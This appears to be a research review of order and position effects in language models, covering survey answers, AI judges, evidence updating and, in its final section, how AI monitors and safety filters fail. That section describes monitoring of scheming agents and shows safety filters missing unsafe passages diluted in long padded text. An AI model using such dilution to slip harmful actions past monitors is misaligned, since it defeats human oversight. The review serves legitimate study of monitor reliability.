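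In a survey of people, balancing the order of the answer options leaves an estimate of public opinion, even if an imperfect one. With models, it left very little, so most of what had looked like opinion came from the options' letters and positions. This also undermined earlier attempts to work out whose opinions a model represents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed most similar to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

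### Reversed rating scales

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) gave Phi-3-mini, a model with fewer than 4 billion parameters, rating-scale questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. They told it to answer as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. The model answered each question 500 times, and the researchers reversed the scale for a random half of these.

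They converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.47 with the scale in its original order and 0.26 with it reversed, a shift of about 0.2 towards the options listed last. The averages for the ten groups differed by at most about 0.06 in either order. The order of the scale therefore affected the overall results more than the persona did, though averages over many questions can hide differences on individual ones. Versions of the model that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts from each group shifted by 0.13 to 0.30 in the same direction.

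People who fill in written scales tend to show a weaker bias in the opposite direction, towards the end listed first. Williams and colleagues suggest that the model's bias may be strong because the model is small. A bias towards later options seems to be common among models. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, cites a study by Rupprecht and colleagues in which 18 models answered World Values Survey questions in 334,800 simulated interviews. Almost all of the models favoured later options.

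### The QQ equality and saturated answers

Kang's own experiment tested the QQ equality, the prediction that question order does not change the share of people who give matching answers to two questions. The prediction nearly held in a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. The share who called Clinton honest was 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came after Gore's. For Gore, the share was 68% when his question came first and 60% when it came second. But the share who gave different answers about the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

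Kang tested 18 pairs of questions on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Ten pairs came from real surveys, three were copies with the names changed, and five were new. Kang read off the probability the model gave to each answer to the first question, instead of collecting sample answers. He then placed each possible answer in the conversation in turn and read off the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying the first probability by the second gives the probability of every combination of answers, including rare ones.

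Five pairs satisfied the equality to within 2 percentage points and 13 violated it. But Kang warns against reading much into either number, because 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, meaning that the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. In a survey where 60% of people say yes, an earlier question can change some people's answers and not others'. A saturated model behaves more like a single respondent, whose answer changes either completely or not at all.

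For example, one pair of questions passed the test even though support for each proposal changed by 39 percentage points when the order changed. In one order, the model always answered no to both questions. In the other, it answered yes to both with a probability of 39% and no to both with a probability of 61%. The two answers matched every time in both orders, so the equality held exactly. The model answered by choosing the letter A or B, and the 39% is an average over the two ways of assigning those letters to yes and no. The probability of two yeses was about 68% with one assignment and 9% with the other.

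Swapping the letters changed the conclusion about the equality for 4 of the 13 pairs that used letters. In another pair, the share of mismatched answers was 56 percentage points lower in the first order than in the second, but 92 points higher after the swap. Kang also told the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll. This changed many answers, but 7 of the 8 pairs tested this way were still saturated.

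Kang therefore recommends checking for saturation before treating a model's probabilities as a population's answers. The evidence comes from one small model, though Phi-3-mini showed a related problem, giving the same answer every time to between 6 and 17 of the 193 questions, depending on the persona. Adding personas to a prompt does not guarantee the variety of opinion that a survey measures.

### Settling ties or changing preferences

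Order effects do less harm if they only break ties. A student who guesses C whenever they have no idea of the answer loses nothing by it. But if position can also overturn a preference, a model may reject the option it would otherwise choose.

Some evidence fits the idea that order settles ties. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on exam questions with the options in every possible order. A model that already knows the answers has little room to show a bias, which is the ceiling effect in the title. This may partly explain why newer models showed so little position bias on the multiple-choice questions described in the previous section. The Collective Intelligence Project reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that models sorting ambiguous items into categories changed their answers nearly every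 time the wording of the prompt or the order of the categories changed.

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) separates ties from overturned preferences by using temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. At temperature 1, it picks answers at random according to their probabilities. The researchers show a pair of options equally often in both orders and count how often the model chooses each option.

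| Share choosing one option at temperature 0 | Share at temperature 1 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| About 100% | Above 50% | Robust preference |
| About 50% | Above 50% | Fragile preference |
| About 50% | 50% | Indifference |

Their example shows why this can work. Suppose a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and whichever comes first gains 0.2. At temperature 0 the first option always wins, so across both orders each wins half the time and the model looks indifferent. If random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction is added to the first option's value, A wins 62.5% of the time when A comes first, and B wins 87.5% of the time when B comes first. Across both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time. If the two options had equal values, each would win half the time.

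The researchers applied the test to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all released in 2024. The models chose paint colours for a child's room from pairs at four levels of quality. At temperature 0, every model chose the same position at least 98% of the time at every level. At temperature 1, the models significantly preferred one colour in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and level. The other four may be true ties or preferences too weak to detect, since with 50 answers in each order, a split had to reach about 61 to 39 to count as significant.

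This is good evidence that position does more than break exact ties, although the preferences it overturned may have been slight. Yin and colleagues excluded pairs in which a model consistently preferred one colour, so order effects would probably be rarer in pairs chosen at random. Colours also have no correct ranking, so the model's choice was "inferior" only by the standard of its own answers at temperature 1.

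Models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. They showed the same pattern when comparing CVs for four professions.

| Model | Colours: levels where the first option had the advantage | CVs: levels where the first option had the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Top two of four | Top one of four |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Top one | Top one |
| Llama 3 8B | Top three | Top two |

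Satisficing, or accepting the first satisfactory option, would also lead a person to favour the first of two good options, but it does not easily explain the models' choices among three. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour at the second-lowest level, while Llama 3 8B never chose it at the second-highest. Yin and colleagues know of no similar preference for the middle in people. They suggest that models may compare each option with a standard learned in training, but this doesn't explain the results with three options either.

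Order also influenced the choice more than the candidates' gender did. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man's CV with a woman's at temperature 0, it chose the woman 54.8% of the time and the candidate in the favoured position 92.8% of the time. An employer who checked such a system only for gender bias would miss the larger effect of order.

### Judges of summaries

Comparing two texts is one of the main uses of AI judges. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, found that position has more influence when the two answers are closer in quality. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* examined what determines whether a judge favors the first or the second text.

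Four models each summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian. Judges had picked the longer summary in 74% of the pairs they decided, so the researchers made every summary about a tenth as long as its article, which reduced the figure to 57%. Every judge then compared all 1,200 pairs in both orders, once with the article before the summaries and once after.

The table shows how often each judge chose the same position in both orders, and so picked a different summary each time. The last two columns compare total disagreement between the orders when the judge had to choose a summary and when it could answer "equal".

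| Judge | Place of the article | First position both times | Second position both times | Disagreement, forced choice | Disagreement, "equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 42.8% |
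| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 38.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 31.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a strong primacy effect when the article came first and a recency effect when it came last. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A researcher who tested only one layout would have concluded that the judge favours the beginning or the end, but the effect depended on where the article was.

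The size of the imbalance also helps distinguish position effects from noise. A judge whose answers varied at random would choose the first position both times about as often as it chose the second both times, so noise cannot explain a split of 52.3% to 1.0%. GPT-OSS-120b's results with the article last do fit the random pattern, so many of its reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

The researchers think that judges choose by position when they cannot tell which summary is better, but they found only weak direct support for this. Pairs where the judge's choice changed with the order had an average similarity in meaning of 0.876 (out of a maximum of 1), compared with 0.868 for pairs with a consistent winner. However, nearly all the summaries were very similar, and two texts can cover the same facts without being equally good. The consistent choices suggest that the judges had real preferences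 in some cases. Among groups of three summaries where a judge chose the same winner of each pair in both orders, at most 1.7% contained a contradiction, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Allowing "equal"

When judges were allowed to declare a tie, outright reversals became less common in seven of the eight settings, as expected if judges use position to settle ties. But total disagreement rose in six of them, because judges often called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. With GPT-5-mini and the article first, reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but another 26.4% were called a tie in just one order.

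DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the new option, "equal", in only one of the 1,200 pairs with the article first and in none with the article last. With the article first, its disagreement still rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Offering "equal" made it choose the first summary more often, in 84.5% of its judgments instead of 75.6%. Adding a permitted answer can therefore change a judge's position bias even when the judge almost never gives that answer.

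The option to call a tie worked better in a different procedure, in which judges rated four qualities separately and wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them. Together, the tie option and the written analysis cut total disagreement by 44 to 65% compared with rating the qualities without either. Much of the gain came from ties. Judges called the summaries equal in both orders in 51 to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner in only 9 to 29%. Nobody checked whether people would also have called those summaries equal.

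### Two versions of the same story

A benchmark that Lech Mazur (2026) published in April makes the choice harder still by having judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same short story. Judges see each pair in both orders and rate each version from 1 to 7, but do not have to name a winner. The benchmark contains 193 pairs and tested 27 models, according to *Ingest*, a summary of the benchmark's repository.

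The median model changed its winner in 45% of the pairs where it made a decisive choice in both orders. GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting had the highest rate, 66%, which is more than random choice alone would produce. A judge that ignored the stories and chose one position 78% of the time would get the same result. Long reasoning before an answer may have reduced position bias in the retrieval tests, but it did not prevent position bias here.

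On average, models chose the first story 63% of the time and rated a story 0.26 points higher when it came first. Mistral Large 3 was an outlier that favored the second story. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but only 55% of its pairs produced a usable decision. If the flip rate applies to those pairs, the model chose the same story in both orders in about 44% of all pairs. Mazur considers ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the best overall because they combined low flip rates with more usable decisions.

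### Comparison with people

Mazur concludes that people look less biased by order than the models do, citing the analysis of 548 Gallup experiments described earlier. But a flip rate of 45% is not comparable with Gallup's average shift of 2.2 points, because opposite changes cancel out in a survey average.

The benchmark's other figure allows a fairer comparison. If a story wins 63% of the time in first position, it wins about 37% of the time in second, a difference of about 27 points when calculated from the unrounded figures. The table lists this and two other results alongside the human ones.

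| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | 2.2 points towards the last option, in telephone polls | About 27 points towards the first, averaged over 27 judges |
| Answering on a reversed scale | 3 to 17% of the scale's length, towards the end listed first | About 20%, towards the end listed last (Phi-3-mini) |
| Answering two questions in either order | Share of matching answers differed by 0.4 points (Clinton and Gore) | Differed by more than 2 points in 13 of 18 pairs (Qwen3-4B) |

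Models read their options, so people who read are a better comparison for the first row than people on the telephone. The school pupils who filled in the tobacco questionnaire favoured the first option, as most of Mazur's judges did, but by 6.9 points at most. The tasks still differ, because many people already have a view on a poll question, whereas a judge has little basis for choosing between two versions of one story. People might also show large order effects if they had to choose between the stories, and a fair test would give them the same 193 pairs.

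The explanations for human order effects apply to models less well than the experimental designs do. Satisficing theory predicts primacy in people who read the options, but models that answered World Values Survey questions mostly showed recency. When models judged summaries, moving the article could reverse the direction of the order effect, and in the colour experiment the direction depended on the quality of the options. How people respond to a list is therefore not a safe basis for predicting how a given model will respond to it.

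The consequences of a fixed order also differ. In a typical Gallup question with two options, the average order effect would change an option's support by about 2 points between first and last place. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in 75.6% of its judgments when the article came first. If a company used it this way to compare two equally good summarising systems and always put the same system's summary first, that system would be chosen about three-quarters of the time.

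## Experiments in which models update on a sequence of evidence

A monitor usually has to combine several pieces of evidence into one estimate, such as the probability that an agent misbehaved. Researchers have tested models on tasks like this by changing only the order of the evidence, as Asch and later psychologists did with people.

### One strong finding among neutral ones

Igoe and colleagues published the most detailed of these experiments in October 2026. Their benchmark contains 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology, such as whether a drug makes a gene more active in a type of cancer cell. Each hypothesis comes with up to 16 short findings from published data, some closely related to it and others barely relevant. The researchers held back the experiment that directly tests the hypothesis and used its result as the correct answer, which most experiments on people lacked.

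The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B both with and without a reasoning trace (text in which the model works through the problem before answering). They also trained three versions of Qwen3 on the benchmark, called Ibis0. One states a probability immediately, one writes a reasoning trace first, and the third is a classifier, which outputs a number directly instead of writing words.

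The main measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if it was false), so lower scores are better. Half the hypotheses were true, and a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol did not score significantly better than that, although they gave true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones about three-quarters of the time. The classifier had the best score of all seven models, 0.177.

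The position probe described earlier, in which one strong supporting finding is placed at different positions among nine neutral ones, used 256 hypotheses from each area. The table adds the other four models and the uncertainty of each result. A positive number indicates a primacy effect, and the last column shows what a shift of that size would do to a belief of 50%.

| Model | Effect in decibans | 95% interval | 50% becomes |
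|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning trace | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning trace | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning trace | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, reasoning trace | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

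The classifier was the most accurate model and also the most sensitive to order. A developer who chose a model by its Brier score would have picked the classifier without learning about its primacy effect. The classifier differs from the other Ibis0 models in its output, training objective and training method, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences caused the effect.

All of these effects are much smaller than the 3.4 decibans that Qiao and Lagnado found in people who judged a criminal case step by step, but the tasks are not comparable because the criminal case had strong evidence on both sides. In Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment formula, a neutral item leaves the belief unchanged, so the formula predicts no order effect in the position probe. A model that scores near zero on the probe, as GPT-5.6-sol does, could therefore still be affected by order when the evidence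 conflicts.

Some of the differences between models may also come from how strongly they react to evidence. A model that gives a finding too much weight in every position may also show a larger shift when the finding changes position. If a model's updates are the right size, an update of 5 decibans should go with a 5-deciban change in the odds that the hypothesis is true. On average, every model's updates were too large. Qwen3's updates without a reasoning trace were about eight times the right size, and the classifier's were more than twice the right size. Ibis0 without a reasoning trace came closest to the right size, and its remaining error was not statistically significant.

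### The effects of reasoning and training

Adding a reasoning trace changed the position effect by −0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and −0.45 in Ibis0. The Qwen3 estimate is uncertain (interval −0.96 to −0.01), but the similar result in Ibis0 suggests that reasoning has this effect with or without the training.

Igoe and colleagues describe this as a reduction in bias, which is accurate for Qwen3. In Ibis0, however, the trace turned a primacy effect of 0.18 into a slightly larger recency effect of 0.27. Reasoning seems to have shifted the models towards later evidence by a roughly fixed amount, so whether it reduces bias depends on the model's order effect without reasoning. This shift may occur because a model that discusses the findings in order reaches the last ones just before it answers, but the probe did not test this.

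Training also had mixed results. It reduced the primacy effect of the model that answers immediately from 0.69 to 0.18 decibans, but the classifier, trained on the same hypotheses, ended with an effect of 1.01 decibans. The training rewarded accurate probabilities and did not directly reward giving the same probability when the order of the evidence changed.

### Evidence on both sides

In a second probe, Igoe and colleagues made an opposing copy of a supporting finding by reversing the direction of its result. Models judged each finding alone and then both together. If the two findings are independent, the weight of the pair in decibans should equal the sum of their separate weights. The average discrepancy was 7.54 decibans for Qwen3 without a reasoning trace, 4.16 for the classifier, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.26 for GPT-5.6-sol.

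The researchers showed the pair in both orders and averaged the results, so these figures do not include order effects. They suggest that some models have more trouble combining conflicting evidence than ignoring its position. But a careful reader might also depart from the sum, because two findings that are identical except for opposite results look like a recording error, which would be a reason to distrust both.

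In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested the effect of the order of conflicting evidence. Naphade collected 1,635 controversial yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argue for one answer or the other. Naphade first recorded a model's answer without any documents, then gave the model equal evidence for and against that answer, with the supporting side either first or last.

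All the models tested were more likely to keep their original answer when the supporting evidence came first, which is a primacy effect. For Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of keeping the answer was 3.5% higher than in the reverse order. The effect is small, but the documents were real web pages and the evidence was mixed, as it is in many records.

The study also concluded that step-by-step reasoning does not correct the models' biases, because it changed the average probability of a "yes" by less than half a percentage point. However, the models answered first and were told to reason only afterwards. The comparison also measured the effect of reasoning on answers overall, not on the order effect. This finding therefore does not contradict the result from Igoe and colleagues, whose models reasoned before they stated a probability.

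Repetition had a much larger effect than order. When every document opposed its original answer, DeepSeek-R1-8B changed that answer on 67.6% of questions if the documents were independent and 76.5% if they were rewordings of a single document. As with the two copied alerts in the earlier example, a rewording should add almost no evidence. Shuffling the documents would not fix this, because every order would still contain the copies.

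### Asch's lists

*On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Asch's personality words. The study generated 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, but one description listed the three favourable traits first and the other listed the three unfavourable ones first.

In one version, the model saw both candidates and had to choose one for an interview. In the other, it rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5, and Hämäläinen compared the two ratings. The table shows which candidate did better.

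| Model | Task | Favourable traits first | Unfavourable traits first | No preference or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Choose one | 65.5% | 31% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | Rate separately | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Choose one | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rate separately | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Choose one | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rate separately | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

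GPT-4o showed primacy when it chose between the candidates and recency when it rated them. Gemini showed no preference when choosing and strong recency when rating. Claude refused to choose because the two candidates had the same characteristics, but its separate ratings also showed recency. So a model that recognises equivalent descriptions when they are side by side can still be affected by order when it sees only one of them.

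The separate ratings match Asch's experiment more closely, because each person in it heard only one list. Asch's listeners mostly showed primacy, while the models' ratings showed the opposite. These models date from 2024, and the study used one wording for each task, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models or other prompts. The reversal in GPT-4o still matters because both tasks used the same traits and the same model.

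### Asking during the evidence or at the end

People in Qiao and Lagnado's first study showed recency only when they judged step by step, so the timing of the question can matter. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026), in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, tested whether timing has a similar influence on language models. They found that many models showed the opposite biases to humans, and that these biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

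This last result does not necessarily conflict with the earlier tests in which recent models showed almost no position bias on multiple-choice and document questions. Those tests measured whether a model knew or found the right answer, not how much weight it gave each piece of evidence.

Early information can also affect how a model carries out a task. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compared giving models ambiguous instructions followed by a clarification with giving them the clarified instructions first. Both models succeeded less often when the ambiguous version came first, although they ended up with equivalent information. The researchers suspect that the models committed to an early interpretation and did not fully revise it. They do not treat the comparison as proof, partly because recency bias could also affect the results.

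### Observations that arrive one at a time

Some experiments give models numbers or outcomes instead of written findings, so researchers can compare the models with an exact statistical method. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, showed models a few points on an unknown curve, one at a time and in different orders. After each point, they recorded the models' confidence and their predictions for the rest of the curve. The models, which included versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen, answered without a reasoning trace.

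For comparison, the researchers gave the same points to a Gaussian process, a standard method that fits a range of possible curves to data. With fixed settings, a Gaussian process ends with the same predictions and confidence whatever order the points arrive in, whereas the language models' final predictions or confidence could depend on the order.

The models' confidence also fell at first and then recovered as more points arrived. This dip came earlier when the most informative points came first and later when they came last. The change in timing is not an error, because the models had different information at each intermediate stage. The dip itself may also be reasonable, since someone who expected a straight line should become less confident after seeing a point far from it. The Gaussian process never becomes less certain as points are added, but that is because its settings fix the kind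 of curve in advance. The differences in the final state are better evidence of an order effect, though they do not show whether early or late points counted for more.

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) report a strong preference for recent information in an experiment on repeated choices. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choose between two options 100 times. After every choice, the models and people saw what both options had paid. In one task, option A always paid nothing, while option B paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise.

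The researchers compared each choice with two simple rules. One rule is to pick the option that gave the higher reward in the last round, and the other is to pick the option with the higher average reward so far. The table shows how often the choices matched each rule, averaged over four tasks. Models received the history either as a normal chat or as a full list in every new prompt.

| Who chose | Matched the last round | Matched the average so far |
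|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 91% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 84% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 78% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 82% | 61% |

After option B produced its rare loss, the models usually avoided it in the next round and then went back to it almost immediately. People's reactions to a rare event lasted longer and changed over many rounds. The models still followed the latest outcome when they were given the full history, so forgetting probably doesn't explain their behavior.

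Horowitz and Plonsky did not present the same outcomes in different orders, so their results are indirect evidence of an order effect. The instructions also did not say that the payoffs would stay the same. When payoffs can change, it makes sense to give recent outcomes more weight, although using only the last round would rarely be best.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, proposed a way to measure this kind of weighting. After 2 to 15 button presses, people and models had to name which of four buttons was most likely to show red. That button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%.

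The researchers fitted a memory parameter, β, to the choices. When β is positive, the weight of an observation made k rounds ago is multiplied by exp(−βk). With β at 0.2, an observation from five rounds ago counts for 37% as much as the latest one, and one from ten rounds ago for 14%. When β is negative, the weights shrink from the first observation onwards, which is primacy. When β is zero, every observation gets full weight. This method can estimate the direction of an order effect without shuffling the observations, but it depends on the rest of the behavioural model being right.

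Extended reasoning made the models much better at using the evidence. When GPT-5 answered without extended reasoning after 15 rounds, the button it named had on average a 52% probability of being the target, given what the model had seen. With extended reasoning, the average was 80%. Between games of 2 and 15 rounds, accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points for models with extended reasoning, but by only about 3 for models limited to a one-token answer. This comparison alone does not establish recency, because a model that used only the latest observation would gain little from a longer game, but a model that guessed would also gain little.

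### The martingale test

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. Some researchers have proposed that it is approximately Bayesian. If it were exactly Bayesian, the order of interchangeable examples, such as flips of the same coin, would not matter. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether it is Bayesian in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by checking a related requirement called the martingale property.

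Suppose a model sees two heads and one tail and gives the next flip a 60% chance of heads. The model then generates that flip itself, adds it to the prompt and predicts again. The invented flip contains no information about the real coin, so over many repetitions the average prediction should remain 60%. One Bayesian rule would predict 67% after an invented head and 50% after an invented tail. Heads come up 60% of the time, so the average is

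0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60.

A model that predicted 80% after a head and 50% after a tail would predict 68% on average. It would have become more confident in heads without learning anything about the coin.

Falck and colleagues illustrate the danger with a clinical trial in which a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions depend on the order in which it fills in the missing results, the company's decision could depend on that order too.

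The researchers tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated another 25, although GPT-4 often did not. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. Most models also failed a test with normally distributed numbers. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian.

A model can pass the martingale test and still show an order effect. For example, a model might always move its prediction 20% of the way towards the latest outcome. From a 60% prediction of heads, it would go to 68% after a head and 48% after a tail. Weighted by the model's own 60% prediction, these average 60%, so it passes. But it also shows a recency effect, because a head followed by a tail takes it to 54.4%, while a tail followed by a head takes it to 58.4%.

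Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order sensitivity rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that how much accuracy a model loses matters more. They measured this in bits of log loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to what happens. After 256 observations, each with two possible outcomes, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than a Bayesian method's, and Qwen2.5-14B's was 0.011 bits higher.

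Even losses this small leave room for noticeable order effects. When the correct probability is 50%, a model that is always wrong by 8 percentage points loses about 0.020 bits. Chlon and colleagues prove an inequality that, for a loss of 0.020 bits, allows a typical difference of up to about 17 percentage points between the predictions from two random orders. The actual difference may be much smaller, but a model can predict almost as well as a Bayesian method on average and still give different decisions depending on the order of the evidence in cases close to a threshold.

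In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of earlier answers with five sampled separately from the model greatly reduced the drift, and fine-tuning on a measure of consistency also helped.

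This shows that the violation can be temporary, but the martingale property requires more than stable average probabilities. Also, the sequence consisted of the model's own answers, whereas a monitor reads evidence from other sources. The experiment did not test whether shuffling such evidence would change the final probability.

### Whether one direction holds across tasks

The experiments that measured a direction do not agree on one.

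| Task | Earlier material counted for more | Later material counted for more |
|---|---|---|
| One strong finding among neutral ones | Ibis0 classifier, Qwen3, Ibis0 without reasoning | Claude Opus 5, Ibis0 with reasoning |
| Balanced documents for and against | Llama-3.1-70B and the other models tested | None |
| Choosing between two trait lists | GPT-4o | None |
| Rating trait lists separately | None | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
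| Repeated choices with feedback | None | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash |

Hogarth and Einhorn's theory, developed for people, predicts the opposite pattern. It predicts primacy for a short, simple list judged once at the end, but the models' ratings of trait lists showed recency. It predicts recency for complex evidence, but the models that read several web paragraphs on a controversial question showed primacy.

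Different models took part in different tasks, so the differences in the table could come from the task, the model, or both. Comparisons within a single model are more informative. GPT-4o's order effect reversed when it gave a rating instead of a choice. Ibis0's reversed when it wrote a reasoning trace, although the versions with and without the trace were also trained separately. A result on one task is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will weigh a long agent transcript, especially if it answers in a different format or with a different reasoning setting.

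## Tests of AI judges and monitors on transcripts and logs

The record of an AI agent's work can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them routine, so tests on transcripts mostly measure whether monitors detect harmful events, not how they weigh them.

### How a monitor reads a record

A typical record contains the user's requests, the agent's calls to its tools, and the tools' replies. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), monitors read such records without the agent's private reasoning, write out their own reasoning, and then give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The researchers found that this scale worked much better than a yes-or-no answer at low false-alarm rates. They recorded a 5 if a monitor refused to answer or gave no valid score. This rule could distort a test of how record length affects monitors, because if invalid answers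 became more common in long records, the average scores of harmful and harmless sessions would both move towards 5.

A monitor that reads a finished record gives an end-of-sequence judgment, and the important event could be anywhere in that record. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a step-by-step design, in which the monitor checks each new step of a model's reasoning against everything before it and can halt the model immediately. In this design, the newest step is always last in the monitor's input, so only the length of the record varies.

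### Separating position from length

Suppose a 20,000-token session contains a harmful action at its midpoint. An experimenter can add 800,000 tokens of harmless activity in three ways.

| Harmless text added | Total length | Tokens before the action | Tokens after it | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| All before | 820,000 | 810,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
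| Half before, half after | 820,000 | 410,000 | 410,000 | 50% |
| All after | 820,000 | 10,000 | 810,000 | 1% |

The three long records differ only in position, so comparing them measures the effect of position. Padding the original session equally on both sides keeps the action's relative position at 50% but moves it much further from both ends. Putting all the padding before the action keeps its distance from the end the same but changes its relative position. No single comparison with the original session changes length while holding both relative position and distance from the ends fixed, so a good test combines several lengths with several positions.

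Adding text also makes the action a smaller share of the record. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tried to separate this dilution from the effect of length itself. They tested 15 safety filters, counting two models twice because they scored them in both a strict and a loose mode. Safety filters are models that label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. The researchers placed a short safe or unsafe passage at one of five positions in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Such filters check what a text says, not what an agent does, so the results may not carry over to monitors.

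On average, the filters detected 76.0% of unsafe passages in the shortest texts and 25.1% in the longest. The table shows five of them.

| Filter | Detection rate, 256 words | Detection rate, 32,768 words | False-alarm rate, 256 words | False-alarm rate, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict mode) | 87.9% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
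| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |

Qwen3Guard's detection and false-alarm rates both fell, so it had become more reluctant to flag anything. It had also become worse at telling safe and unsafe texts apart, since the gap between the two rates shrank from 73 to 29 points. At the longest length, about 40% of WildGuard's answers were unusable, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors, which probably explains most of its apparent false alarms.

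To remove the dilution, the researchers filled other texts entirely with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection fell from 85.4% in the shortest texts to 67.5% in the longest, a drop of 18 percentage points, compared with 51 in the main test. They concluded that dilution causes most of the loss. However, filling a text with copies also gives the filter many chances to detect the passage and puts a copy at every position, including those where detection is easiest, so repetition or position may explain part of the difference.

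Measurements inside six of the filters support the dilution account. From the shortest texts to the longest, the filters' attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The researchers then multiplied attention to the passage by eight in a selected 5% of attention heads, which raised detection in long texts by 6.4 points. Doing the same in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention to the passage therefore affects detection, but this intervention recovered only a small part of the loss.

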